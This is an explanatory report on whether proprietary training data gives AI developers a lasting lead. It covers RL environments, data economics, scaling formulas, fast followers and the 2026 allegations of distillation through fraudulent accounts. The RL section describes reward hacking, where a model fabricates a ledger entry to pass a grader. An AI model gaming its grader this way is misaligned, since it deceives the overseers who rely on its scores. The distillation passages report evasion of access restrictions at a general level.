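# Proprietary training data as an advantage for AI projects: buying it and stealing it

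## What proprietary training data is and how AI projects obtain it

Proprietary training data is AI training material that its holder can keep others from using, through secrecy, contract or law. Company records, exercises that professionals write for pay, laboratory results and government files can all qualify. Ordinary web pages do not, because any competent rival can collect them too. Developers such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, built their early models largely on public text. They have turned to private sources as the supply of unused public text runs down.

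Observers disagree about how much proprietary data helps AI projects. Some expect a project with good proprietary data to keep a long *lead*, the time a rival would need to match its current abilities. Others expect that a *fast follower*, a developer that reproduces the leaders' abilities some months later and usually at lower cost, will catch up whether or not it has the data.

### How a model learns to do the accounts

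An AI model of this sort is a network of connected units, and the strengths of the connections (the *weights*), rather than hand-written rules, determine what it produces. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that an algorithm adjusts the weights during training when the model makes mistakes.

Suppose a developer wants a model that can prepare a company's monthly accounts. At the end of each month, a bookkeeper has to match the ledger against the bank statement and explain every difference, record costs whose bills haven't arrived yet (accruals), and explain any gap between the results and the budget.

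The first stage is *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict very large amounts of text or other data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts that model's training text at more than ten trillion tokens (words or parts of words). The web holds textbooks, accounting standards, published annual reports and questions from struggling students. A model can learn from these what an accrual is, and enough accounting to pass exams. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett et al., 2026) cites a 2023 trial in which OpenAI's GPT-4, given ten worked examples, averaged 85.1% across four professional accounting exams.

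Doing the monthly work is harder. The same researchers, from Mercor and the finance-software company Ramp, invented ten companies, each with an accounting system, spreadsheets and PDFs as they would stand at the end of a month. They then gave nine models 160 bookkeeping tasks. The best model met 56.4% of the grading criteria. Given eight attempts at each task, no model got more than 21.5% of the tasks fully right even once. These scores are for models of July 2026, and newer ones have come out since. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* attributes roughly seven in ten failures of the top three models to reasoning, and few to an inability to find the right information. For example, a model might spot a discrepancy and then leave it out of the final journal entry. Mercor is a *data vendor*, a company that makes or brokers training data for AI developers, so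 it has an interest in showing that models need more practice. However, it has released one more invented company, with ten tasks, for anyone to try.

Developers try to supply the practice in *post-training*, later training on smaller, chosen material that teaches a model to do tasks well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* credits a growing share of recent gains to post-training and to extra computing power at the time of use. Much of the material is *expert data*: tasks, answers and grading rules that paid professionals write for training or testing models. Mercor's 160 accounting tasks, which it keeps private as a test, show what goes into expert data. Benchek and colleagues employed 42 accounting experts with a median of 11 years in the profession. Each task has a short request like one an accountant gets from a manager, seven or eight files that the model must find and read, a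 reference answer, and on average about 14 pass-or-fail grading rules. The experts planted contradictions in the files for the models to catch. The team also checked every document against public sources, so that no model could have memorised it in pretraining.

A developer can train a model on material like this in two ways. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the developer shows the model good solutions and adjusts its weights to make similar ones more likely. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model tries the tasks itself. This requires an *RL environment*, a simulated workplace that gives the model tasks and scores its attempts.

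Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the trade for a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, describe how the scoring works. In the accounting case, the environment would contain the company's files and working copies of a spreadsheet and a ledger program, and the task might be to reconcile the March bank account. The model attempts the task many times. A grader, often a second model that has the accountants' rules, scores each attempt, and the training algorithm reinforces the steps that led to high scores. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, the model learns nothing because there is no difference to learn from. Several interviewees therefore wanted tasks that a model already solves at least 2 or 3% of the time. Their biggest worry was *reward hacking*, in which a model satisfies the grader without doing the job. For instance, it could invent an entry to make the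 ledger balance, and a careless grader would pass it.

Training data differs from *grounding data*, the records a model consults while doing a task. *Legal Implications in AI Development and Deployment*, by the law firm Sidley Austin, compares training data to a student's textbook and grounding data to the facts in an exam question. A bank statement that a model reads to prepare this month's accounts is grounding data, and reading it doesn't change the model's weights. What a model learns in training stays in its weights even if the developer later loses the data or the licence to it expires.

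### What the public web lacks

Developers that sell general-purpose models in the European Union now publish outlines of their training sources, using the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). OpenAI lists partnerships that may include access to non-public archives, and private datasets from other third parties. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists similar sources, plus printed texts the company acquired. Neither developer names any private dataset. In *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the Irish research group AIAL gave Anthropic's outline a C for transparency because it describes the data only at a high level. So outsiders mostly know such datasets by type, and five types matter here.

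**Records of work in progress** are the closest to the accounting example. They are held by employers and by the companies that run the software people work on. A company's published annual report gives the final figures, but its own files also contain the first reconciliation that failed, the email to the warehouse about a missing invoice, and the correcting entry two days later. A model could learn from these files the order in which people do things and how they recover from a mistake. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) repeats an estimate that the large models have used less than 0.01% of the world's data, with most of the rest in private databases, behind logins or in specialist collections. That estimate measures volume, and much of the unused data must be worthless for training.

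**Commissioned expert tasks** don't require an existing archive. They can teach models a practitioner's judgement on the specific cases that current models get wrong. OpenAI reports that it worked with experienced professionals to create data representing knowledge work. A developer holds the tasks if it made them itself or paid for sole use. Otherwise, the vendor holds them and can sell the same set to several customers. According to Barber and Denain, some developers create the tasks in-house, partly to avoid paying the vendor's margin and partly to keep outsiders from learning what they are training for.

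**Users' interactions with a product** belong in practice to whoever runs the product. When a bookkeeper overrules a model's treatment of an invoice, they flag an error and supply the correction. Thousands of these corrections show where the model fails in real use. OpenAI may train on what individuals do in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool, unless they opt out. Anthropic uses the chats and coding sessions of users who allow it, and may add data from its employees' use of unreleased models. Older platforms have similar data. *Layered Data, Layered Power* (Radsch, 2026) gives the examples of Microsoft, which trained on content from the professional network LinkedIn and the code library GitHub, and Google, which has YouTube. Increasingly, such companies either forbid outsiders to copy this material or charge them for it.

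**Scientific and sensor measurements** are held by hospitals, drug companies, satellite operators and carmakers. Models can learn patterns from them that nobody has ever written down, such as which tumours respond to a drug or how cyclists behave at a junction. A bookkeeping model would gain little from them. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list deals for anonymised patient and genetic data from the health company Tempus and for daily satellite images from Planet Labs. One of the best collections of this kind of data, the Protein Data Bank of molecular structures, is free to everyone.

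**State archives** hold tax returns, court and health records, land registers and military imagery. A tax authority has the accounts of many companies and the errors its inspectors found in them, which together are close to ideal training data for a bookkeeping model. Confidentiality rules keep most of this closed, but governments do open some of what they collect, such as images from Europe's Copernicus satellites.

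### Non-rival and excludable

Data is *non-rival*, meaning that one firm's use of it leaves just as much for others. *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2019) contrasts it with a kilogram of rice or an hour of an accountant's time, which are gone once consumed. Ten developers could train on the same month-end files at once, each with the full set. Data is also *excludable*, meaning that its holder can refuse access, by locking the files away or by making everyone who receives them sign a contract.

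Jones and Tonetti put both properties into a small model of an industry, with self-driving cars as the example. There are N firms. Each produces an output Y and generates data in proportion to it, so that the data available to any one firm is

D = [αx + (1 − α)x̃N]Y

Here x is the share of the firm's own data that it may use, x̃ is the share of other firms' data that it may use, and α is the weight of its own data relative to theirs. Since data is non-rival, x̃ can equal 1 for every firm at once. But data is also excludable, and firms can keep x̃ close to 0 by withholding their data from each other. Jones and Tonetti expect many to do so for fear that a rival with their data would displace them.

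In these terms, a thief raises its own x̃ and leaves the victim's x unchanged. The victim still has every file and can train as before, but it loses exclusivity and whatever lead that gave it. The size of that lead depends partly on α, because the closer α is to 1, the less a firm gains from anyone else's data, whether bought or stolen.

It is less clear how excludable data is in practice. Jones and Tonetti think data can be easier to guard than ideas, because a firm can encrypt a large dataset and monitor its use, while engineers take ideas with them when they change jobs. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call data only partly excludable because it is so easy to copy. These views are compatible, since a holder has good control until the first unauthorised copy gets out and very little after that. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas also point out that even an honest sale carries some of this risk, because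 a buyer has to examine a dataset to judge it and may then be able to copy it.

Law and contracts help the holder to some extent. The law protects valuable information as a *trade secret* as long as its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. An *exclusive licence* lets one customer use the data, and the holder promises not to license it to anyone else. Customers pay more for this promise because the data is worth less to them when more rivals have access to it.

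Copying does harm the original in one case, when the data is used to test models. If a developer trained a model on Mercor's 160 accounting tasks, the model would in effect have seen the answers, and Mercor could no longer use those tasks to test it.

### Routes of acquisition

| Route | What happens | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | The holder keeps the data and sells permission to train on it | Lawful |
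| Commission | A developer pays professionals or a vendor to create new data | Lawful |
| Purchase | A developer buys a company or its records | Lawful |
| Partnership | A developer and another organisation share data or build it together | Lawful |
| State supply | A government opens its archives to chosen developers or to all | Lawful |
| Collection from users | A developer trains on what people do in its products | Lawful with valid consent, otherwise disputed |
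| Scraping | A program copies web pages in bulk | Disputed |
| Distillation | A developer trains one model on the outputs of another | Lawful with its own model, disputed with a rival's |
| Insider copying | An employee or contractor takes data without permission | Criminal |
| Break-in | An outsider hacks into the holder's systems and copies data | Criminal |

Deals often combine several of these. In 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook, bought 49% of the vendor Scale AI. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas record the deal as an equity stake in exchange for data services. Partnerships can be looser. Barber and Denain mention Anthropic's work with Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and think product companies in such arrangements probably help build environments around their own software.

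Distillation means training a model on another model's outputs. Companies commonly do this with their own models, and OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra partly on material that its earlier models had generated. A rival that collects another company's model outputs in bulk may get some of what the model learned from that company's private data, without access to the data itself. Anthropic's terms of service forbid using Claude to develop competing models, according to company documentation quoted by the software developer Willison (2026).

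A vendor can unknowingly sell data that one of its contractors stole, so careful buyers ask about *provenance*, the record of where data came from and with what permission. Sidley advises buyers to specify in the contract who owns each part of a dataset, and to have the seller confirm in writing that it has the right to license all of it.

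## The case that exclusive data gives a lasting lead

People who expect exclusive data to give a long lead seldom set out their whole argument in one place. Pieced together from their writing, it begins with the claim that developers are using up the public text they all share. Most of that text is finished work, which doesn't show how people produced it, and the organisations that hold records of that process refuse to share them widely. A developer with a popular product also collects its users' corrections, which improve the product and attract more users, who supply more corrections. If all this is true, a project that gets ahead on data should stay ahead.

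Will DePue's *A Stargate for Data* comes closest to a full statement of this case. DePue, an engineer who had recently left OpenAI, observes that computing power is a commodity, since developers buy the same chips and build the same sort of data centre. DePue thinks their models have seemed alike so far because they learned from much the same internet, and expects them to grow apart as each developer turns to data that no one else has. DePue thinks this is already happening, with OpenAI ahead in mathematics and Anthropic in cybersecurity. This is an insider's impression, without measurements, and DePue credits the leads partly to dedicated research teams as well as to data.

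### New datasets or new ideas

The argument rests on the belief that a model's abilities depend mainly on its data. The AI researcher Jack Morris defends that belief in *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets*, an essay reprinted in the magazine Freethink. Morris counts four breakthroughs on the way to today's language models. He argues that the methods behind them were old, and that each time developers had found a way to use a new source of data at scale. For example, the usual way of training a model to predict text goes back to Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s, and the kind of reinforcement learning that developers now use goes back to 1992.

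| Breakthrough | New source of data | Who else could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Deep neural networks for images (2012) | ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures | Anyone, since it was public |
| Transformers, the network design behind most language models (2017) | The text of the web | Anyone able to copy and store it |
| Training on human preferences (2022) | People's judgements of which answers are good | Anyone who paid people to judge |
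| Reasoning models (2024) | Automatic checkers, such as calculators and compilers | Anyone who could run them |

The first two columns follow Morris. The last shows that none of the four sources was exclusive, so this history is weak support for a lasting lead. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024. By January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek had released R1, which was roughly equal to o1 in mathematics and science, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026). The history also falls short of showing that ideas don't matter, because the web was full of text before 2017 and, by Morris's own account, developers needed the transformer to make use of it.

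There is some better evidence that data limits how well a model can perform. Morris describes researchers who spent about a year adjusting a different network design and ended up with roughly the performance of a transformer trained on the same data. *The Salience of Data*, from the investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives, quotes a similar observation made in 2023 by James Betker, an OpenAI engineer, that nearly all models trained on one dataset reach the same result, given enough size and training time. So a developer with only the data its competitors have can expect only about the same performance, however clever its engineers. These observations don't show how long a developer with better data would stay ahead, because they compare only models trained on the same data.

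Morris's guess that the next breakthrough will come from video suits the argument better, because Google owns YouTube, which receives about 500 hours of video every minute.

### Public text is finite

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Will we run out of data?* that there are about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text written by people, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate excludes text too poor to train on and accounts for the benefit of training on the same text more than once. Their 80% interval for when developers would be using all of this text ran from 2026 to 2032.

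This forecast replaced one from 2022, in which the same organisation, Epoch AI, predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024, from a stock of around ten trillion tokens. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages were better training material than books and scientific papers, which made the estimated stock about five times larger. They also found that models can usefully be trained on the same text several times, which multiplied the estimate by another two to five. Another finding of that size could change the dates again.

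The dates also depend on how much developers *overtrain*, which means training a model on more text than would make the best use of their computing power. They often do this because a small model trained on a lot of text is cheaper to run than a large model trained on less. Epoch AI calculated that the stock would last until 2027 if developers overtrained by a factor of five, but only until 2025 at a factor of 100.

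Researchers still rely on the 2024 estimate. DePue repeats its figure of 300 trillion tokens, and *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) cites the forecasts of exhaustion and adds that computing power is still growing faster than the supply of data. It is hard to know whether any developer has reached the limit. OpenAI's published figure for GPT-6 Astra is more than ten trillion tokens, which could mean any share of the stock from about 3% up.

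*FLUX* (2026) argues that the problem lies in the programs that clean web pages for training, rather than in the supply of text. These programs either throw away too much or keep too much rubbish. The paper's improved cleaner got 50 billion usable tokens from one copy of the web, compared with 40 billion for a leading earlier system. That 25% gain is useful, but a single gain of this size would delay a shortage only briefly if developers keep multiplying the size of their datasets. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) takes another approach, training a model to turn human text into extra training text that stays faithful to the original.

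The research organisation Forethought, in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), thinks progress in 2025 was slower than it would have been with more good web text, but that reinforcement learning made up the difference. This is compatible with the case for a lasting lead, which only requires the shared supply of data to matter less each year, so that developers have to look for gains in sources their rivals can't access.

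### Why coding came first

When programmers fix a fault in a public GitHub project, anyone can read the exchange years later, whereas an accountant's corrections stay in the company's own files. If a billing program charges the wrong tax on refunds, for example, the GitHub record might include a user's report, a programmer's proposed change with a note explaining it, a colleague's objection that the change breaks another case, the revised version, and an automatic test confirming that it works.

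Sean Cai, who advises on the trade in training data, thinks this difference explains why AI became useful for programming before other office work. In a talk, *State of Data* (2026), Cai says that for a field to be easy to teach, people must be able to break its tasks into steps they can check, they must agree on what a correct result is, and new examples of checked work must keep appearing. Programming meets all three conditions. Tests check the code, programmers share an idea of what working code is, and they explain their changes as they make them in a nearly endless public record. Finance, medicine and law meet each condition less well, and most of their examples are inside companies. Cai says data vendors have been asking AI companies to sell the logs of their office chat and task-tracking software.

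In the essay *An AI Bubble is a human data problem*, Cai distinguishes finished files, which record *states*, from records of work in progress, such as a manager's instructions to a trainee, which record *process*. Brendan Foody, chief executive of the data vendor Mercor, makes a similar point about law in *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, an October 2025 episode of the podcast Conversations with Tyler. In many areas of law, he says, nobody has written down the right way to approach a problem, and a model will struggle until someone puts that knowledge into its training data.

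DePue makes this testable by predicting that today's models would be as good at accounting, legal advice and many medical tasks as they are at software engineering if they had as much training material for those fields as for code.

A rival explanation is that code comes with tests, which a developer can use to score a model's attempts even without a record of how people solved the problem. If the tests were the main cause, a developer could catch up in accounting without seeing a real company's files, by writing good tasks and grading rules as Mercor and Ramp did for their ten invented companies. Cai's conditions mix the two explanations, since only the supply of examples concerns records.

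Another problem for the argument is that GitHub's public code was open to every developer. Coding is a good example of what records of process can do for AI, but it doesn't show that exclusive data gives anyone a lead. For exclusive data to give a developer a lead in the next trade, that developer must have access to records that most others can't get.

### Why holders refuse

Foody gave two reasons why so much of this material stays closed. Few people outside the industry understand what it is good for, he said, and there is "a little bit of fear" about what AI will do to people's jobs. He was answering the podcast's host, the economist Tyler Cowen, who had asked why economics journals, which are non-profits, don't simply give AI developers their referees' reports.

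A bank has more reason than a journal to keep its files private. In the same Conversations with Tyler episode, Foody predicts that investment bankers, who now analyse one company after another, will instead teach a model once how to do the analysis and then reuse the model. A bank that handed over its files would be helping to automate work that it now earns fees for doing again and again.

A commenter on DePue's essay argues that a company whose advantage comes from rare knowledge shouldn't expect to keep that advantage if it sells the knowledge to a developer serving the whole industry, because competitors can then pay for access to it. The commenter expects most large companies to insist that AI suppliers keep none of their data, and to change supplier as soon as they suspect cheating. The commenter also says that many of the publishers that let OpenAI train on their archives in 2023 and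 2024 now regret it because they have come to value the material more highly.

In 2024, Epoch AI also doubted that developers would use private material such as messages at scale, because of legal problems and because the platforms that hold it compete with each other. But that doubt applied to every developer, and if holders turn everyone away, nobody gets a lead. The argument works only if holders make an exception for one project and keep the others out.

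Such exceptions exist. Foody, in *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, says that much of Mercor's business is custom data, which separate teams make for a single customer to own. Cai describes Anthropic as the developer most eager for exclusive rights when a vendor creates a new kind of RL environment. But data is non-rival, so Mercor can also sell the same dataset to several customers. Foody says it has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on such datasets, because it makes no sense for ten developers each to build the same thing.

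Even when a company keeps its files to itself, developers can pay its former employees for their knowledge of how the work is done. El Chmouri (2025) reported in *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers' workload* that OpenAI had more than 100 former investment bankers helping to train its models, including people from JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs. It paid them $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models.

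### Corrections from users

A company can collect training data from people using its product, without having to get it from an outside source such as a bank. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works at Tencent Cloud, part of the Chinese technology company Tencent. The Tencent Cloud tool suggests code while a programmer types. It records the code before and after the cursor, then tracks the programmer's edits. Once the programmer moves to another file or changes the surrounding code, the system treats whatever code now sits between those two parts as the right answer. A second model shortens this code to the length of one suggestion, and the developers train the tool to produce that version directly next time.

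After this training, programmers accepted 35.7% of the tool's suggestions, up from 25.7%. The improvement carried over to users outside the company, and performance was still rising as Dong and colleagues added data. A rival can't get these records from a vendor, because they are created only when someone uses the tool. However, the experiment shows only that corrections improve the product, and doesn't test whether the better product then attracts more users. The method is also public, so any company with enough programmers among its customers could copy it.

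Coding agents, which write and run code with little supervision, are the usual example of the full loop. The argument is that Anthropic's Claude Code attracted many users early, improved by learning from what they did, and so gained more. MBI Deep Dives finds this plausible but notes that the product only really took off in December 2025, and that OpenAI's Codex has been gaining on it. The loop is too recent to provide much evidence about lasting leads. The newsletter also relays a theory that Elon Musk's xAI could overtake Codex by training on data from Cursor, a popular coding tool that it acquired. If that theory is right, even users' corrections can be bought, by acquiring the company that collected them.

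The loop also conflicts with the claim that companies with valuable data refuse to share it. A bank that won't sell its files is unlikely to let an AI supplier train on its analysts' corrections, and large customers can usually get a written promise that the supplier won't. The more companies guard their knowledge, the more the loop has to rely on individuals and small firms, whose work is often simpler. A defender could reply that even these users generate enormous traffic, which shows where models fail. That seems right for programming, where individuals do serious work, but less so for investment banking.

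Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, writes that data from users, bundling AI with other products, and switching costs all help protect established AI companies when a rival releases a comparable model. Taboga is unsure how long the data will protect them, since that depends on how well and how cheaply rivals can use distillation. Bundling and switching costs could keep customers with a company even after it loses its lead in ability, so a large market share is weak evidence of a data lead.

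### The weakest link

The claim that holders refuse to share is the weakest part of the argument. They would have to refuse every serious rival for as long as the lead is meant to last. Their refusal would also have to keep rivals from getting the skill the data teaches, but it withholds only one set of files. Thousands of companies close their books every month in much the same way, so a rival that can't get one company's records can approach another, or hire the accountants.

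Defenders of exclusive data fairly answer that the substitutes are worse. When a vendor asks a former banker to make up a realistic deal, the result tends to be tidier than a real one. Cai thinks invented exercises are the right place to start, but that only records of real work take a model "from twenty to eighty percent" of the way to expertise. Cai gives no measurements for those percentages, and used the same talk to announce a business that helps companies make money from their data. It is still believable that real records take a model further, because people who invent a task usually know the answer in advance and leave out the false starts.

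DePue adds that data becomes more valuable as a model gets closer to doing a whole job. A system that does 99% of a job still needs a person beside it, so the dataset that teaches it the last 1% can be worth far more than the ones before it. That last part is mostly rare cases, which are the hardest for a rival to find elsewhere or recall from memory.

Cai also argues that datasets lose value fast, because each new model can already do what last year's exercises taught. A rival that gets an old dataset therefore gains little, but its owner can't rely on it for long either. Cai thinks the durable source of data is a working business that keeps producing new records and has agreed to share them. If so, the lead comes from the relationship with that business, and it lasts as long as the business stays loyal and out of everyone else's reach.

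One can think expert data is very important and still expect the lead it gives to be short. In *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, Kannegieter, a law student who used to work at a machine-learning start-up, calls the industry that makes this data "a core determinant" of progress in AI and of the American advantage at the frontier. Kannegieter argues that the data is a large part of why models kept improving long after developers had copied most of the web. But the essay, a response to a data breach at Mercor, describes the American advantage in specialised data as "rapidly vanishing".

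Better learning methods could shorten the lead without any theft. People learn a trade from far fewer examples than current models need. Forethought expects AI systems that are very good at AI research to find a method at least as efficient as human learning, after which a developer could gather enough data on most jobs in a few months. DePue replies that such advances are slow and hard to predict, and that no method can teach a model what nobody has recorded. The second point is a good reason to think access to private records will stay valuable, but a weaker reason to expect a long lead, because a rival with the same method could also catch up with only a few months of access.

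## The case that a data lead is small and soon lost

Sceptics argue that extra data improves a well-trained model only slightly, and that rivals can match most of the improvement within months. A person can accept either claim without the other.

### What doubling the data does

Researchers judge pretraining by the *loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. In 2022, a team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained several hundred models of different sizes on different amounts of text and found that one formula fitted the results well:

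L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of weights in the model, and D is the number of tokens in its training data. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited weights and data, since nobody can predict every next word. The constants A and B set the size of the losses from having too few weights and too little data, and the exponents a and b set how quickly those losses shrink as N and D grow.

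If a developer doubles D and keeps the model the same size, the last term, B/D^b, shrinks by a factor of 2^b. The DeepMind team estimated b at 0.28, and 2^0.28 is about 1.21, so the term falls by about 18%. To halve it, the developer would need almost 12 times as much data.

The term is also small. With the team's constants (411 for B and 1.69 for E), it is about 0.09 at ten trillion tokens. Doubling the data to twenty trillion tokens would reduce the loss by less than 0.02, or roughly 1% of the total. Adding a private archive of ten billion tokens would increase D by only 0.1% and reduce the last term by about 0.03%. These figures are rough because they extend the formula far beyond the sizes the team tested. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI refitted the formula to the same experiments and put b closer to 0.37. With that value, doubling the data would cut the last term by about 22%, a larger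 but still small gain for twice the data.

Defenders of exclusive data can reply that the formula describes the effect of adding more data of the same kind. It counts tokens, so a month-end reconciliation adds no more to D than product reviews of the same length. The loss is also an average over many kinds of text. A model could become much better at closing a company's books while its average loss hardly changed, because so little of the text involves that task.

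Besides, the formula doesn't cover post-training, where developers use most expert data. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, found that the major recent gains in ability came from developers putting more computing power into reinforcement learning. This finding supports the reply, since reinforcement learning needs tasks for models to practise on, but Kourabi and Patel credit the computing power as well as the practice.

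The reply rebuts the calculation, but data still has diminishing returns. A model probably learns more from its first hundred bank reconciliations than from its second hundred. If so, a new kind of data gives one large improvement and then smaller ones, and a rival might get most of the benefit from a modest sample.

### Buying later for less

The *fast-follower* argument is that leaders pay high prices to get data early, and followers buy similar data later for less. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, the researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) describes a stable pattern in which open models, whose weights anyone can download, are always catching up with closed ones. On this view, followers have kept up partly by distilling the leaders' models and partly by buying RL environments, and they would fall behind if they ran out of money or could no longer get the data they needed.

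Many of these followers are Chinese. Lambert visited several of them and, in Interconnects, called them "the perfect fast-followers", with scientists, data and computing that look much like those of American developers.

*The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, an article in the AI Proem newsletter, reports a story heard repeatedly, off the record, during a week of conversations in Beijing. A leading developer pays about $10 million for a high-quality labelled dataset, and the vendor promises not to resell it for one or two months. After that, Chinese developers such as Zhipu and MiniMax can buy part of the dataset for $1 million to $2 million. Some first distil a model that learned from the full dataset, training on its outputs, and then buy a smaller portion of the data to fill the gaps. They hope to get 80 to 90% of the ability for a tenth to a fifth of the money.

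If the story is right, "three months behind" could mean that a follower waits a month or two for the exclusivity to end, then spends some weeks buying the data and some more training on it. The leader has paid several million dollars extra for that head start.

No one has confirmed these prices, and the resale account depends on three conditions that often fail. The vendor must be free to resell, which it isn't when the customer owns the data, as with Mercor's custom work. The follower also needs a good model to train further. People in Beijing told AI Proem that many developers start from DeepSeek's open models, though the author couldn't verify their examples. Finally, the data must be worth buying, and according to *The data industry is still immature*, Chinese developers find the quality of bought data relatively poor and usually prefer to build their own environments. This weakens the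 resale account but hardly helps the case for a lasting lead, because a follower that can build its own training material doesn't need the vendor.

Followers can also save on research. Epoch AI describes how knowledge spreads as researchers gossip, change jobs or reconstruct a method from public information. Sometimes just learning that a rival has succeeded is enough, because others then put serious effort into the same thing. Knowledge about which data is useful probably spreads this way too. For example, a developer that hears that simulated spreadsheets made a rival's model better at finance can commission similar ones.

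*How far behind are open models?* compares models on nine public and eight private tests. Open models were about four to six months behind the leaders on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. This difference suggests that followers do better on tests they can see and prepare for. Real work is more like the private tests, so the leaders' practical advantage may be closer to eight to ten months. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Neither source separates the effect of data from the effects of computing power and research.

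A gap of about half a year can support either side. Rivals soon match each advance, but a leader that keeps making new ones could stay half a year ahead indefinitely. It would have to keep spending to hold that lead, and buying one exceptional dataset wouldn't be enough.

### Learning from the leader's model

Suppose a developer has trained a model on accounting files that no one else can get. A rival can't read the files, but it may be able to use the model. The rival writes thousands of requests like those an accountant would receive, attaches invented ledgers and bank statements, and stores the model's answers along with any reasoning it shows. It throws out the bad answers, perhaps using the developer's model to grade them, and fine-tunes its own model on the rest. A rival can also use the developer's model to generate tens of thousands of tasks for its own reinforcement learning, as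 Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes.

The rival gets some of the skill learned from the files, but not the files themselves. It can't learn what it doesn't think to ask about, such as an odd tax treatment that came up in three of the original cases.

Long jobs cause a further difficulty, which Taboga explains with a formula. Suppose that at each step the copying model has a small chance ε of departing from what the original would have done, and that these chances are independent. Over T steps, the chance of at least one departure is

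1 − (1 − ε)^T

If ε, the chance that the copy departs from the original's behaviour at any given step, is 1%, the chance of at least one departure is about 10% in a job of ten steps and 63% in a job of a hundred. After a departure, the copy may face a situation that the original's examples don't cover, and it hasn't been taught how to recover. A model trained by reinforcement learning can learn to recover from the mistakes it makes in training. But a rival can start with imitation and then add reinforcement learning.

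Taboga also points out that developers can hide or summarise their models' reasoning, which is the most useful part to copy. Anthropic reports that in its own research, distillation gave significant gains in areas such as coding and the use of software tools, with fewer exchanges than its rivals had collected. It gives no figures for the gains, and it has an interest in showing that distillation is a serious threat.

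### The allegations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (maker of the Kimi models) and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs without permission. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The same month, according to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways round OpenAI's access restrictions to collect outputs systematically. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, extended the allegations to more companies. The table gives the number of exchanges Anthropic attributes to each developer.

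| Developer | February announcement | September announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu | Not accused | Over 3.4 million, in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000, in 20 days of March and April |

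The periods differ, so the totals are hard to compare. DeepSeek's daily rate in July would have been about half of Alibaba's average.

Anthropic alleges that Moonshot mainly wanted Claude's skill at coding, data analysis and multi-step work with software tools. It says DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers for use in reinforcement learning. Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting data, and within 24 hours MiniMax had switched nearly half its traffic to that model. If this is accurate, a follower can start learning from a new model a day after its release, although it still has to train its own model.

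In the September announcement, Anthropic also alleges that for ten days Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as Kimi's, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. It accuses DeepSeek of doing much the same. This would give a company real users' requests paired with a stronger model's answers, which are better training data than answers to invented requests.

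Anthropic says it identified the companies through network addresses, account details and, in some cases, evidence from other firms. Outsiders cannot verify most of this. Anthropic sells a competing product, and it cites the allegations in support of the American export controls on AI chips.

TechInformed reported in February that none of the three accused companies had responded publicly. *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026) reports that in September, Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg and DeepSeek didn't answer a request sent outside office hours. The same article reports that an Anthropic executive acknowledged that Anthropic uses distillation to improve its own models, but objected to doing it without permission.

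The dispute became political after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026. Taboga places the model close to the best American ones, and second only to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a test of long office projects. Within a week of the release, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*).

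Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, joked in reply that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in a record 15 days, since Fable had gone public on July 1 and K3 had launched on July 15. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quotes the joke and researchers who complained that the officials had given no evidence. The Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) also cites the short interval between the releases. The ministry accuses the United States of a double standard, saying that many American companies have distilled Chinese models.

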